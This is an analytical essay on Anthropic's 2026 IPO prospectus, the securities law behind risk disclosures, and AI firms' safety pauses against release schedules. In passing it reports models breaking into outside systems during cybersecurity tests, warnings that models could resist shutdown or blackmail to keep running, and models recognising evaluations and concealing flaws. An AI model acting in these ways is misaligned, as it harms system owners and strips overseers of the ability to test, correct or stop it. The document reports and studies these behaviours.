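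Victims could recover far less than $1.3 trillion. Most of Anthropic's market value comes from investors' expectations of future profit, which a disaster could destroy before any court awarded damages. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of June equalled about a tenth of that value, and suppliers with long contracts would also have claims on that money.

A prospectus can comply with the law without telling the public how large the danger is. Before Anthropic published its filing, State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophe as a set of regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the business, and called a statement about human extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". "Category error" fits the law better, because a company's legal exposure comes from disasters with survivors who can sue.

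### Why the warnings grow and the promises stay vague

Risk factor sections are much longer than the SEC intended. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, has 93 pages of risks. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled that when the agency extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, officials expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary for sections longer than 15 pages. According to National Law Review, it hoped this and other changes would make disclosure shorter and more specific. Many companies kept the long section and added a summary.

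Lawsuits that follow disasters help explain why companies' risk disclosures are so long. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) describes a pattern in which investors find an earlier statement that allegedly played down the danger, then argue that news of the disaster revealed the truth.

Investors can claim damages out of proportion to the original falsehood. Suppose a company put the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent when it knew the chance was 1 percent, and suppose the accident would cut its share price by 30 percent. Disclosing the true chance would have lowered the price by 0.27 percent, which is the understated 0.9 percentage points of risk multiplied by the 30 percent fall. After the accident, investors may sue over the whole 30 percent, more than a hundred times as much.

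Investors rarely sue a company for overstating a risk. Someone who sold shares at a low price after a false alarm could try under Rule 10b-5, but she would have to prove that the company knew it was exaggerating a danger that nobody can measure. Companies therefore have good reason to add a warning and little reason to remove one, so including catastrophe in such a long list of risks is weak evidence that management takes it seriously.

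Specific admissions are better evidence than generic ones because they can do a company more harm. State of AI pointed out that a company gives opposing lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators a document to quote if it describes catastrophic risk in its own researchers' terms. If it plays the risk down, those researchers' public statements contradict the filing. Hubinger's comments could therefore become evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed when the company wrote its prospectus.

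Courts usually treat a vague assurance such as "committed to safety" as puffery, but a claim that the company tests every model for a particular danger before release can be proved false. A lawyer who wants to reduce liability will therefore prefer the vague assurance, even though investors and the public would learn far more from the specific claim. Securities law thus encourages companies to describe dangers at length but safeguards only in general terms.

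### When a possible risk has already happened

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Employees warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. The company kept quiet, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed.

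In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, allowed investors to sue Alphabet over those reports. It held that a warning about what could happen may mislead investors if the company knows that it already has. It dismissed claims over Alphabet's general statements about privacy and security, partly because those statements were puffery. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

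The Ninth Circuit went further in 2023 in a case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the company already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but the court said the warning could be misleading even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it. The SEC had settled its own case over the same warnings in 2019 for $100 million.

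Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors warn about the future rather than describe the present. Most frontier developers are based in California, so the stricter rule matters more for them.

Under that rule, a company whose models have broken into outside systems takes a serious legal risk if it says only that they might. Anthropic disclosed such incidents in its prospectus, and OpenAI will have to decide whether to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. But the rule covers events that have already happened, and no catastrophe on the scale these companies warn about has occurred. The rule can force a company to disclose warning signs, but investors must still judge how much those signs should worry them.

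### AI washing

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that exaggerated what their technology could do.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used machine learning on clients' data to choose investments | It did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
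| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human help, and another company had supplied the early systems | Order to stop, no fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | The SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, April 2025 |

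Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because the company cooperated and its finances were weak. The case against Nate's founder, who had raised more than $42 million from investors, shows that the antifraud rules also apply to private companies.

Investors have made similar claims in private suits. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let part of a case proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, over its statements about using AI in logistics. In March 2025 shareholders sued AppLovin, alleging that it had credited its AI advertising software with growth that came partly from manipulative practices. Apple's shareholders sued that June, claiming that the company had overstated how soon its improved assistant, Siri, would be ready.

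None of these cases involves a claim that a company understated severe risk. Customers, former employees and short sellers can often find out if a product doesn't work, and investors lose money when that becomes known. But someone who suspects a developer of understating the chance of a catastrophe usually has no evidence and no financial loss to claim until something goes wrong.

Exaggerated warnings would be hard to challenge as AI washing. If a company called a model too dangerous to release when its own tests showed nothing unusual, an investor challenging the claim would need the test results and evidence that the speaker knew about them.

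### How the SEC may change the rules

In January 2026, the SEC began reviewing all of Regulation S-K. Atkins complained in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that the rules require companies to disclose a mass of immaterial information. By late November, the review had produced a proposal on executive pay, and the SEC had not yet proposed meaningful litigation reform, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

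Atkins suggested two changes to risk factors in a speech that February. The SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks common to most businesses, so that filings covered only risks specific to the company. Or the SEC could protect companies from liability for leaving out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies. Investors objected to weaker liability, and the New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability," according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

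Either idea could make filings more useful by removing boilerplate about wars and storms. But an AI disaster could also affect most companies, and that risk is generic for a supermarket but specific for the developer of the model. A liability exemption that ignored this difference might excuse the company that knows most about the danger.

A formal SEC proposal from May 2026 would go further for newly listed companies. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would let all of them, whatever their size, leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports for at least five years. A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) named SpaceX as a possible beneficiary. If the proposal takes effect as written, Anthropic could omit risk factors from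 its annual reports until the one it files in 2032, though a new prospectus would still need them.

The SEC argues that a longer transition would encourage companies to go public, and that the companies with lighter duties would account for only 6.5 percent of the market value of shares held by outside investors. But it made that estimate before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, and it asked for comments on whether the largest newly listed companies need five years. Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the agency not to adopt the proposal in its current form (Georgiev, 2026). He noted that about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC analysed could omit risk factors from periodic reports, and that many of them are neither small nor new.

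Investors may also lose some of their access to the courts. In September 2025 the SEC stopped blocking offerings by companies that require shareholders to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process that can rule out class actions. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, prohibits this requirement for federal securities claims. SEC Chairman Atkins raised the possibility that Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, might allow it.

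None of these plans contains a special rule for severe risk from AI. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure, but the recommendation focused on how companies define AI, how boards oversee it and how it affects operations and customers.

Even if the May proposal becomes law, Anthropic would probably keep some risk factors, because the safe harbour for its forecasts depends on meaningful warnings. But it could choose the warnings that best protect those forecasts, such as a paragraph on computing shortages to help protect a revenue forecast. A paragraph on mass casualties adds little protection, and opponents could quote it.

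## What company filings say about severe risk

In the risk factors it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that AI could threaten humanity, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might not notice an acceleration in its own research until afterwards. Anthropic and its lawyers had good reason to word these warnings carefully, because a prospectus carries legal liability.

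### The September draft and the October filing

Reuters read a confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body covered risk factors and 48 described the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The version Anthropic published in October had 93 pages of risk factors, or 28 percent of the 335 pages CBS News counted. The draft's share was 31 percent, but the two totals may not cover the same parts of the document. Nolan put the October filing at roughly 300 pages, and Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, counted 409. The counts probably differ because only some include the financial statements.

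The warnings changed little between the two versions. Readers of both found statements that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might "resist shutdown" or engage in something like blackmail. The financial commitments changed more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* mentions more than $500 billion of spending commitments in the draft, and Mills found $750 billion of computing commitments in October, though the two figures may not count the same contracts. SEC staff normally comment on a draft before a company publishes it, so the passages on severe risk very probably remained after review by both the SEC and Anthropic.

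The length of a risk section is poor evidence of how dangerous a company's products are. Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, the most in Mills's comparison of technology companies and more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, though it builds quantum computers, which few people expect to endanger humanity.

### What Anthropic wrote about its models

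In the sentence about humanity, the danger arises particularly if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI systems, or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another version, in which AI could pose such risks "to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". Reporters often shortened this to human extinction, but "existential" is broader and usually also covers an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

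Anthropic also did not fully endorse the claim. Boston 25 News describes the passage as a discussion of concerns, and Nolan notes that Anthropic admits people hold them even "within our organization". This tells investors that some employees are worried, which is a weaker statement than saying that management expects the danger.

Anthropic was much more specific about events that had already happened. One of the four models that broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests used a password it had found to gain administrator access, Mills reports. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This finding comes from the company's own investigation, but the break-ins are harder to dispute because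 other organisations owned the systems.

The statements about shutdown and blackmail are harder to interpret. CBS News quotes a warning that models could use blackmail to "preserve the model's continued operation or access", and according to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had already behaved similarly. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic's research on sabotage, fraud and manipulation as controlled tests. Researchers often design such tests to elicit misbehaviour, so a bad result shows that a model can act this way but doesn't measure how often it would do so when customers use it.

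A less dramatic admission may matter more. "Potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on assessing safety, Anthropic wrote in the September draft. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, that the tests would catch it 90 percent of the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

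(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1 percent

A pass is much less reassuring if the model recognises tests often enough to halve their effectiveness. If the tests catch the tendency only 45 percent of the time, a model that passes still has a 5.8 percent chance of having it. In the October version, Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result" of their growing skill at concealment.

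This admission weakens nearly everything favourable that Anthropic publishes about its models, because system cards rely on the same kinds of test. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to include it, though its lawyers might have insisted, since an investor misled by a confident claim about testing could sue.

### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work. Anthropic told investors that its models already write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, "including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan). A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment, or plant weaknesses in the training of the next model.

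Anthropic warned that a flaw could pass from one model to the next, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect or repair. In the passage Carpenter quotes, Anthropic says that if it fails to manage this risk, its ability to deploy its most advanced and useful models "could be adversely affected". Securities law requires no more than this, so readers have to work out for themselves how a badly flawed model might affect anyone else.

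The company also wrote that "we may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until it had already happened. Outside evidence supports this warning. The nonprofit METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Its range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. If assessors with access to internal data and staff could not narrow the estimate further, Anthropic's managers may well struggle to notice the next change in time.

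The blogger thezvi reads recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company told investors it would lose to rivals without it. If so, shareholders are funding the same process that the company describes as a danger in its risk factors. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in general terms, in a warning quoted by Mills that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

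### The missing figures

Anthropic came closest to describing the size of a possible disaster when it discussed insurance. It warned that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one incident could produce claims from many customers at once. In the passages that reporters quoted, Anthropic did not say how much insurance it had.

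The lack of a figure for safety spending is more surprising, because Anthropic must know roughly what it spends. In the September draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear and said the work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Hindustan Times reported that the draft gave no figure, and none appears in press accounts of the October version either.

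Anthropic reported elsewhere that month that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power devoted to AI research in a sample week in July. Its bill for training, research and internal use was at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, the cost was about $350 million, or 2 percent of revenue. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to six months and leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost. Anthropic could publish an exact figure in its next quarterly report, but it would first have to decide what counts as safety. For example, it could reasonably classify a filter that blocks hackers and also satisfies a large customer as either a safety or a commercial expense.

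The quoted risk factors also don't tell investors how likely Amodei thinks a catastrophe is, although he has given a figure in public. At an event in September 2025, he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that he meant outcomes such as destabilised societies, existential threats and severe misuse. Nolan describes Amodei's estimates as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what Amodei said at the event. Leaving such a number out of the prospectus was probably prudent, because an opinion stated there can create liability.

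### The founders' letter, the risk factors and the essays

The founders said they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They told prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", which refers to harm caused by people misusing it. According to the risk factors, the models can also cause harm themselves by acting "independently and at scale without human intervention". Amodei's essay of 30 November is mostly about speed during what he called "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

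Anthropic also gave its mission a legal name, "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term in the prospectus, where the company also cautioned that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose. These statements are consistent, since a company can pursue an aim without predicting that it will succeed, but the disclaimer leaves shareholders little basis for holding the company to its purpose.

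Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and the Associated Press's coverage describe the November essay in enough detail to compare it with the risk factors.

| Subject | Risk factors, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrunning safety | Could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to Anthropic's reputation | The industry must slow down; Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible |
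| AI that builds AI | Flaws could spread from model to model, and acceleration could go unnoticed | The law should limit it; Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable |
| Theft of models and data | Possible culprits include foreign states, insiders and applicants with false identities | Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built restricted computing clusters |
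| The training delay | Safety measures could cost revenue and slow Anthropic relative to its rivals | The delay holds Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety" |

Amodei is one of the founders, and US law requires a chief executive to sign the registration statement, so he stands behind all three texts. The texts therefore differ more because of their purposes than because of what their writers believe. In the risk factors, Anthropic described what could go wrong without promising that it could prevent it. In the essay, Amodei paired most dangers with something the company had done or wanted Congress to do. A reader might underestimate the company's efforts from the October text alone, or how uncertain their success is from the essay alone.

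The promise to stop is the most important difference for shareholders. If Anthropic concluded that it could not build AI safely and kept Amodei's promise, it would give up most of the business shareholders had bought. He made that promise in a parenthesis. He did not say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody could easily show that he had broken it.

### One delay, two descriptions

Critics say Anthropic listed the postponement of its next training run as a risk in October, then presented it as safety leadership in November. The claim is probably right, though it rests mainly on one critic's reading of the filing. According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the filing's risk factors, Anthropic had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft.

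The two announcements probably concern the same delay. Six weeks is more than a month, and a decision made before 26 October could easily have delayed a start planned for November. If there had been an earlier, separate delay, Amodei would have had good reason to mention it as more evidence of caution.

The stated reasons overlap but are not identical. Tech Trenches mentions only theft in its account of the October passage. By November the extra time was also meant to improve "the quality of its alignment", a phrase from the essay quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic may have widened the purpose in the five weeks between, or in October it may have chosen the reason investors would find easiest to understand. Stolen weights would cost shareholders money directly, because a thief could run the model without paying.

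Tech Trenches treats the double announcement as evidence of marketing, and it does show that Anthropic got favourable publicity from a fact it had already disclosed. But the October disclosure makes the delay itself more believable, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in it could have led to lawsuits. The disclosure is weaker evidence of the delay's length, since nobody outside the company seems to have seen the original schedule.

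### Candid or understated

Mills called the document "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. But after a close reading, the blogger thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Mills compared the prospectus with those of other companies, and by that standard Anthropic was very open. Readers like thezvi instead compare it with what Anthropic's own staff say. The prospectus's conditional sentence about concerns is mild compared with the September remarks about human extinction by Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research.

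The complaint about safety costs is the more original part of thezvi's reading. Investors usually worry that a company exaggerates its good intentions. If thezvi is right, Anthropic made itself look more like an ordinary profit-seeking business than it is, so shareholders may have underestimated how much revenue its managers would sacrifice. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei described a hold on new general releases and its "costly delays", which fits this reading. The possible underestimate matters more because the founders control most votes, so outside shareholders could not easily overrule such a sacrifice.

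Another of thezvi's conclusions fits the evidence less well. He read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. But the training delay, which Anthropic disclosed in the same document, was unilateral. The delay was short, though, and thezvi may have had a longer slowdown in mind.

Some of the language supports the charge of understatement, whatever anyone's motives. Carpenter, a political blogger who read the filing the day after the shares began trading, complained of euphemisms and "comical understatements". In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making" and cause large-scale harm through "opaque or unsteerable behaviour". Those words could describe either a faulty benefits system or a loss of control over a country's government. Anthropic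 was more specific about the break-ins, telling readers what the model did and in what order.

### SpaceX and the older companies

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages of its June prospectus to risks, including those of launching rockets. It warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, abusive or misleading material and sexual images of people who had not consented, and that such features could attract regulators' attention. These harms are serious for the people affected, but they are far smaller than severe risk. Yet Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Four months after SpaceX listed, Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing.

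In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia treated AI mainly as a legal, reputational and competitive risk. Microsoft came closest to describing severe risk when it acknowledged that poor AI practices, its own or other companies', could cause incidents that harm society. Alphabet and Meta listed problems such as harmful content, discrimination, copyright claims and breaches of privacy. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, discussed controversy over AI's effects on employment and human rights. It also noted that governments had restricted exports because they feared misuse, which had already reduced its sales.

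Senior people at two of these companies had given much stronger warnings in public. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Meta's cautious filings were more consistent with its public position, since Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears.

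Size explains part of the difference from Anthropic. Suppose a frontier model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost its developer $500 billion. The expected loss of $5 billion is about 0.4 percent of the value of a company worth $1.3 trillion, but only about 0.1 percent for one worth $4 trillion. The larger company's lawyers can more easily judge the risk immaterial, even though the danger to the public is the same. Habit is probably also a factor. A company that has filed annual reports for decades usually starts from last year's text, and adding a sentence about human extinction would lead readers to ask what had changed.

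Those reports predate the break-ins of summer 2026. The first annual reports in which Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia can discuss the break-ins are due in early 2027.

### What thousands of filings show

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies, combining keyword searches with closer reading. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. They increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many described the risks in generic terms or said little about what they were doing to reduce them.

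The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Reputational damage was the most common, disclosed by 38 percent of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent. Most of these companies buy AI rather than build it, so they have little reason to discuss humans losing control of it.

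A count cannot show why companies began to write about AI. ChatGPT came out midway through the period, the SEC warned companies about misleading AI claims, and law firms offered clients standard wording. Each of these would have raised the total even if no company had learned anything new about its risks. A filing that omits a danger also doesn't show whether the company's board judged it immaterial or never discussed it.

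Word counts also combine different meanings. Carpenter found "harm" or "harmful" 135 times in Anthropic's filing, but Anthropic also uses "harm" for damage to its reputation. A search for "extinction" would miss a sentence about existential risk, while a search for "AI" would return that sentence along with a routine remark about software costs.

Reading by hand can separate some of these cases. Basnet and colleagues did this to distinguish companies' concrete AI plans from vague ones. Researchers could sort risks the same way, recording whether the event had already happened, how it would come about, what it might cost and what the company was doing to prevent it. By those criteria, SpaceX's paragraph on Grok's two modes is more informative than Anthropic's sentence about humanity, because it names the product features and the kinds of harm they could cause.

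## What companies did when safety and release dates collided

A company can disclose risks frankly and still release every model on schedule, so its conduct is separate evidence of how seriously it takes them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model or paused some training. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and the leading developers kept releasing models between the pauses.

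### When an action is convincing

A costly signal is an act that persuades because a company without the claimed quality would find it too expensive. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, with education as his example. Suppose that being thought careful is worth B to an AI developer, in sales, recruits and friendlier regulation. Backing its safety statements costs a careful company c and a careless one k. The statements separate the two only if

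c < B < k

Two hypothetical developers could each promise not to sell a new model until outside testers find no serious fault in it. For each, a week's delay costs $0.4 billion and a reputation for care is worth $2 billion. The careful developer has most of its safeguards ready and expects to wait two weeks, at a cost of $0.8 billion. The careless one would need ten weeks, at a cost of $4 billion. Only the careful developer gains by making the promise, so customers and regulators can infer from it that the developer is careful. They can't infer this from an essay about the dangers of AI, because it costs next to nothing and both companies would publish it.

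A pause is evidence that a company values safety only if it costs more than the reputation it earns. Suppose a six-week pause costs every developer $2.4 billion. If the reputation gained is worth $3 billion, all of them will pause, including those that care only about money. If it is worth $2 billion, pausing loses $0.4 billion, so those companies won't pause, but a company that would pay $1 billion for the extra safety will. A sacrifice is therefore stronger evidence when customers, investors and politicians reward it less. Outsiders must also be able to check that the sacrifice happened, since a company can claim to have delayed a model that wasn't going to be ready anyway.

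### The release game

Even a careful company may release early if it expects a rival to do so. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier, so a two-player game is a fair simplification. The profits in the table are invented and are given in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B releases |
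|---|---|---|
| A delays | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| A releases | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B delays, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A earns 2 by releasing and nothing by delaying. A does better by releasing either way, and so does B. So both release and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had delayed.

With these numbers, a government could make delay the better choice for a company, whatever its rival did, by fining early release more than $2 billion. The companies might also keep a bargain without a law, because they release models repeatedly. A company that broke the bargain would gain $1 billion once and then lose $1 billion in every later round. The bargain can hold if each round has at least an even chance of leading to another.

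A company that expects one model to win the race by building its own successors does not expect another chance to compete. The prospect of such recursive self-improvement therefore gives companies a reason both to want a joint delay and to cheat on it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it rewrote in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused alone, its least careful rivals would decide how fast the field moved, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. On this view, pausing alone would harm the public as well as the company. The argument assumes that rivals would move about as fast without Anthropic. Amodei weakened that assumption in his November essay when he admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

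A company in this position can sensibly promise to slow down if its rivals do too. But the promise requires nothing of the company until they agree, so no one can use it to tell careful companies from careless ones. Anthropic made such a pledge in June, and Tech Trenches described it as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

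Tech Trenches argues that the warnings are marketing, citing a list of dates that starts in 2019. That year OpenAI called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and Amodei led the research team that built it. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic's confidential filing, its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay about AI that builds itself. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reports that in May 2023, OpenAI released a free ChatGPT app for the iPhone two days after Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI.

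If the warnings are marketing, they should emphasize how powerful the models are, appear near launches and share sales, and rarely delay a product that sells. Their timing is weaker evidence than it seems. From June to November 2026, Anthropic released at least four models and took three steps towards its listing, so a date picked at random from those six months had a nearly 60 percent chance of falling within ten days of one of these events. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings.

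Amodei's own explanation is sincere belief combined with a "race to the top". He thinks careful choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that someone will build it anyway. A safety-minded company at the frontier can publish safety techniques, attract staff who care about responsible practices, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. Competitors then copy what works. Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, after years of covering companies, that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it".

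If this explanation is right, Anthropic will sometimes accept real losses, and rivals will then adopt its practices. It will also keep releasing new models, because Amodei believes a leading company has more influence. The theory is hard to disprove because a release and a delay can both count in its favour. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but says their example makes building AI look acceptable for everyone. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) objects that racing to the top also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that the "top" Anthropic offers is far too low.

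David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put forward the third explanation in October 2025. He accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic frightens politicians into writing rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reached a similar conclusion without doubting Amodei's sincerity. He thinks Amodei calls only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making the testing it already does compulsory for everyone. If this explanation is right, we would expect a company to support rules it already meets or can easily afford to follow, and to resist rules that would stop its own releases.

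Fewer people publicly argue that companies are acting to protect themselves legally, perhaps because this explanation is less dramatic. If it is right, companies would write long warnings and vague assurances, because securities law rewards both, and would remove any commitment they could be accused of breaking. They would delay a release only if it might bring lawsuits or a regulator's attention.

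One company can have all four motives, because different people act for it. A researcher may write a warning out of fear, a marketing team may repeat it because it impresses customers, a lobbyist may take it to Congress, and a lawyer may copy it into a prospectus. Most evidence can therefore show only that a motive was present or that it was too weak to determine what the company did.

### The record in 2026

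| Date | Pledge or warning | Action | Likely cost to the company | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | It removed the promise to do so alone | None; the change removed a possible future cost | Anyone, by comparing the two policies |
| February to June | Anthropic warned that Mythos could find flaws in almost any software | It gave access only to selected partners before a general release in June | Part of its lead and some sales, less whatever computing power it saved | Anyone could see the limited release; only Anthropic knew when the model was ready |
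| August | OpenAI said it would strengthen its controls after the Hugging Face break-in | It paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | Some weeks of research | OpenAI's staff |
| September | Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace of improvement | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later | None visible | Anyone |
| September | Anthropic said it had always put a substantial part of its efforts into AI risks | It reported that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in one week of July | Computing power that could have served capability research | Anthropic's staff and embedded evaluators |
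| September | Meta cited safety and security concerns | It delayed a Muse model | Unknown | Meta's staff |
| September | Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies | It released one Gemini model and announced another, with limited access at first | Little, apart from the limits on access | Anyone could see the releases |
| Late September | OpenAI said its most capable models needed better safeguards | It paused more training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably large: the sales of a new flagship model | Anyone could see that the model had not appeared; only insiders saw the tests |
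| November | Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely | Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks and stopped putting new frontier models on general sale | At most about $2.8 billion in a quarter, probably much less | Customers could see the hold on sales; only Anthropic knew the original training date |

### Actions that fit every explanation

Anthropic could release a finished model such as Opus 5.5 on 22 September without breaking the rule Amodei (2026) had set out ten days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although the release looks like the plainest contradiction in the table. Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress.

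The release doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations. A company that used warnings as advertising would have released the model, and so would one that wanted to stay ahead to influence the others. A company lobbying for regulation would wait for a law that also bound its rivals before holding back, and no lawyer would object to selling a tested product. Outsiders would have learned far more if the company had held the model until outside evaluators arrived.

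Google also moved ahead with new models after a safety incident. In May, its Gemini models broke into three companies during a test of the models' hacking skills, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, iClarified reported. On 30 September it announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, which 9to5Google described as Google's new frontier model.

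Google restricted access to Argon at first, which could reflect caution, a shortage of computing power or an ordinary staged launch. Alberto noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly supported Amodei's September proposal. But Google does not seem to have announced its own pause in those weeks. Endorsing a joint delay while continuing to release until one exists fits the release game's prediction, whatever a company's leaders believe.

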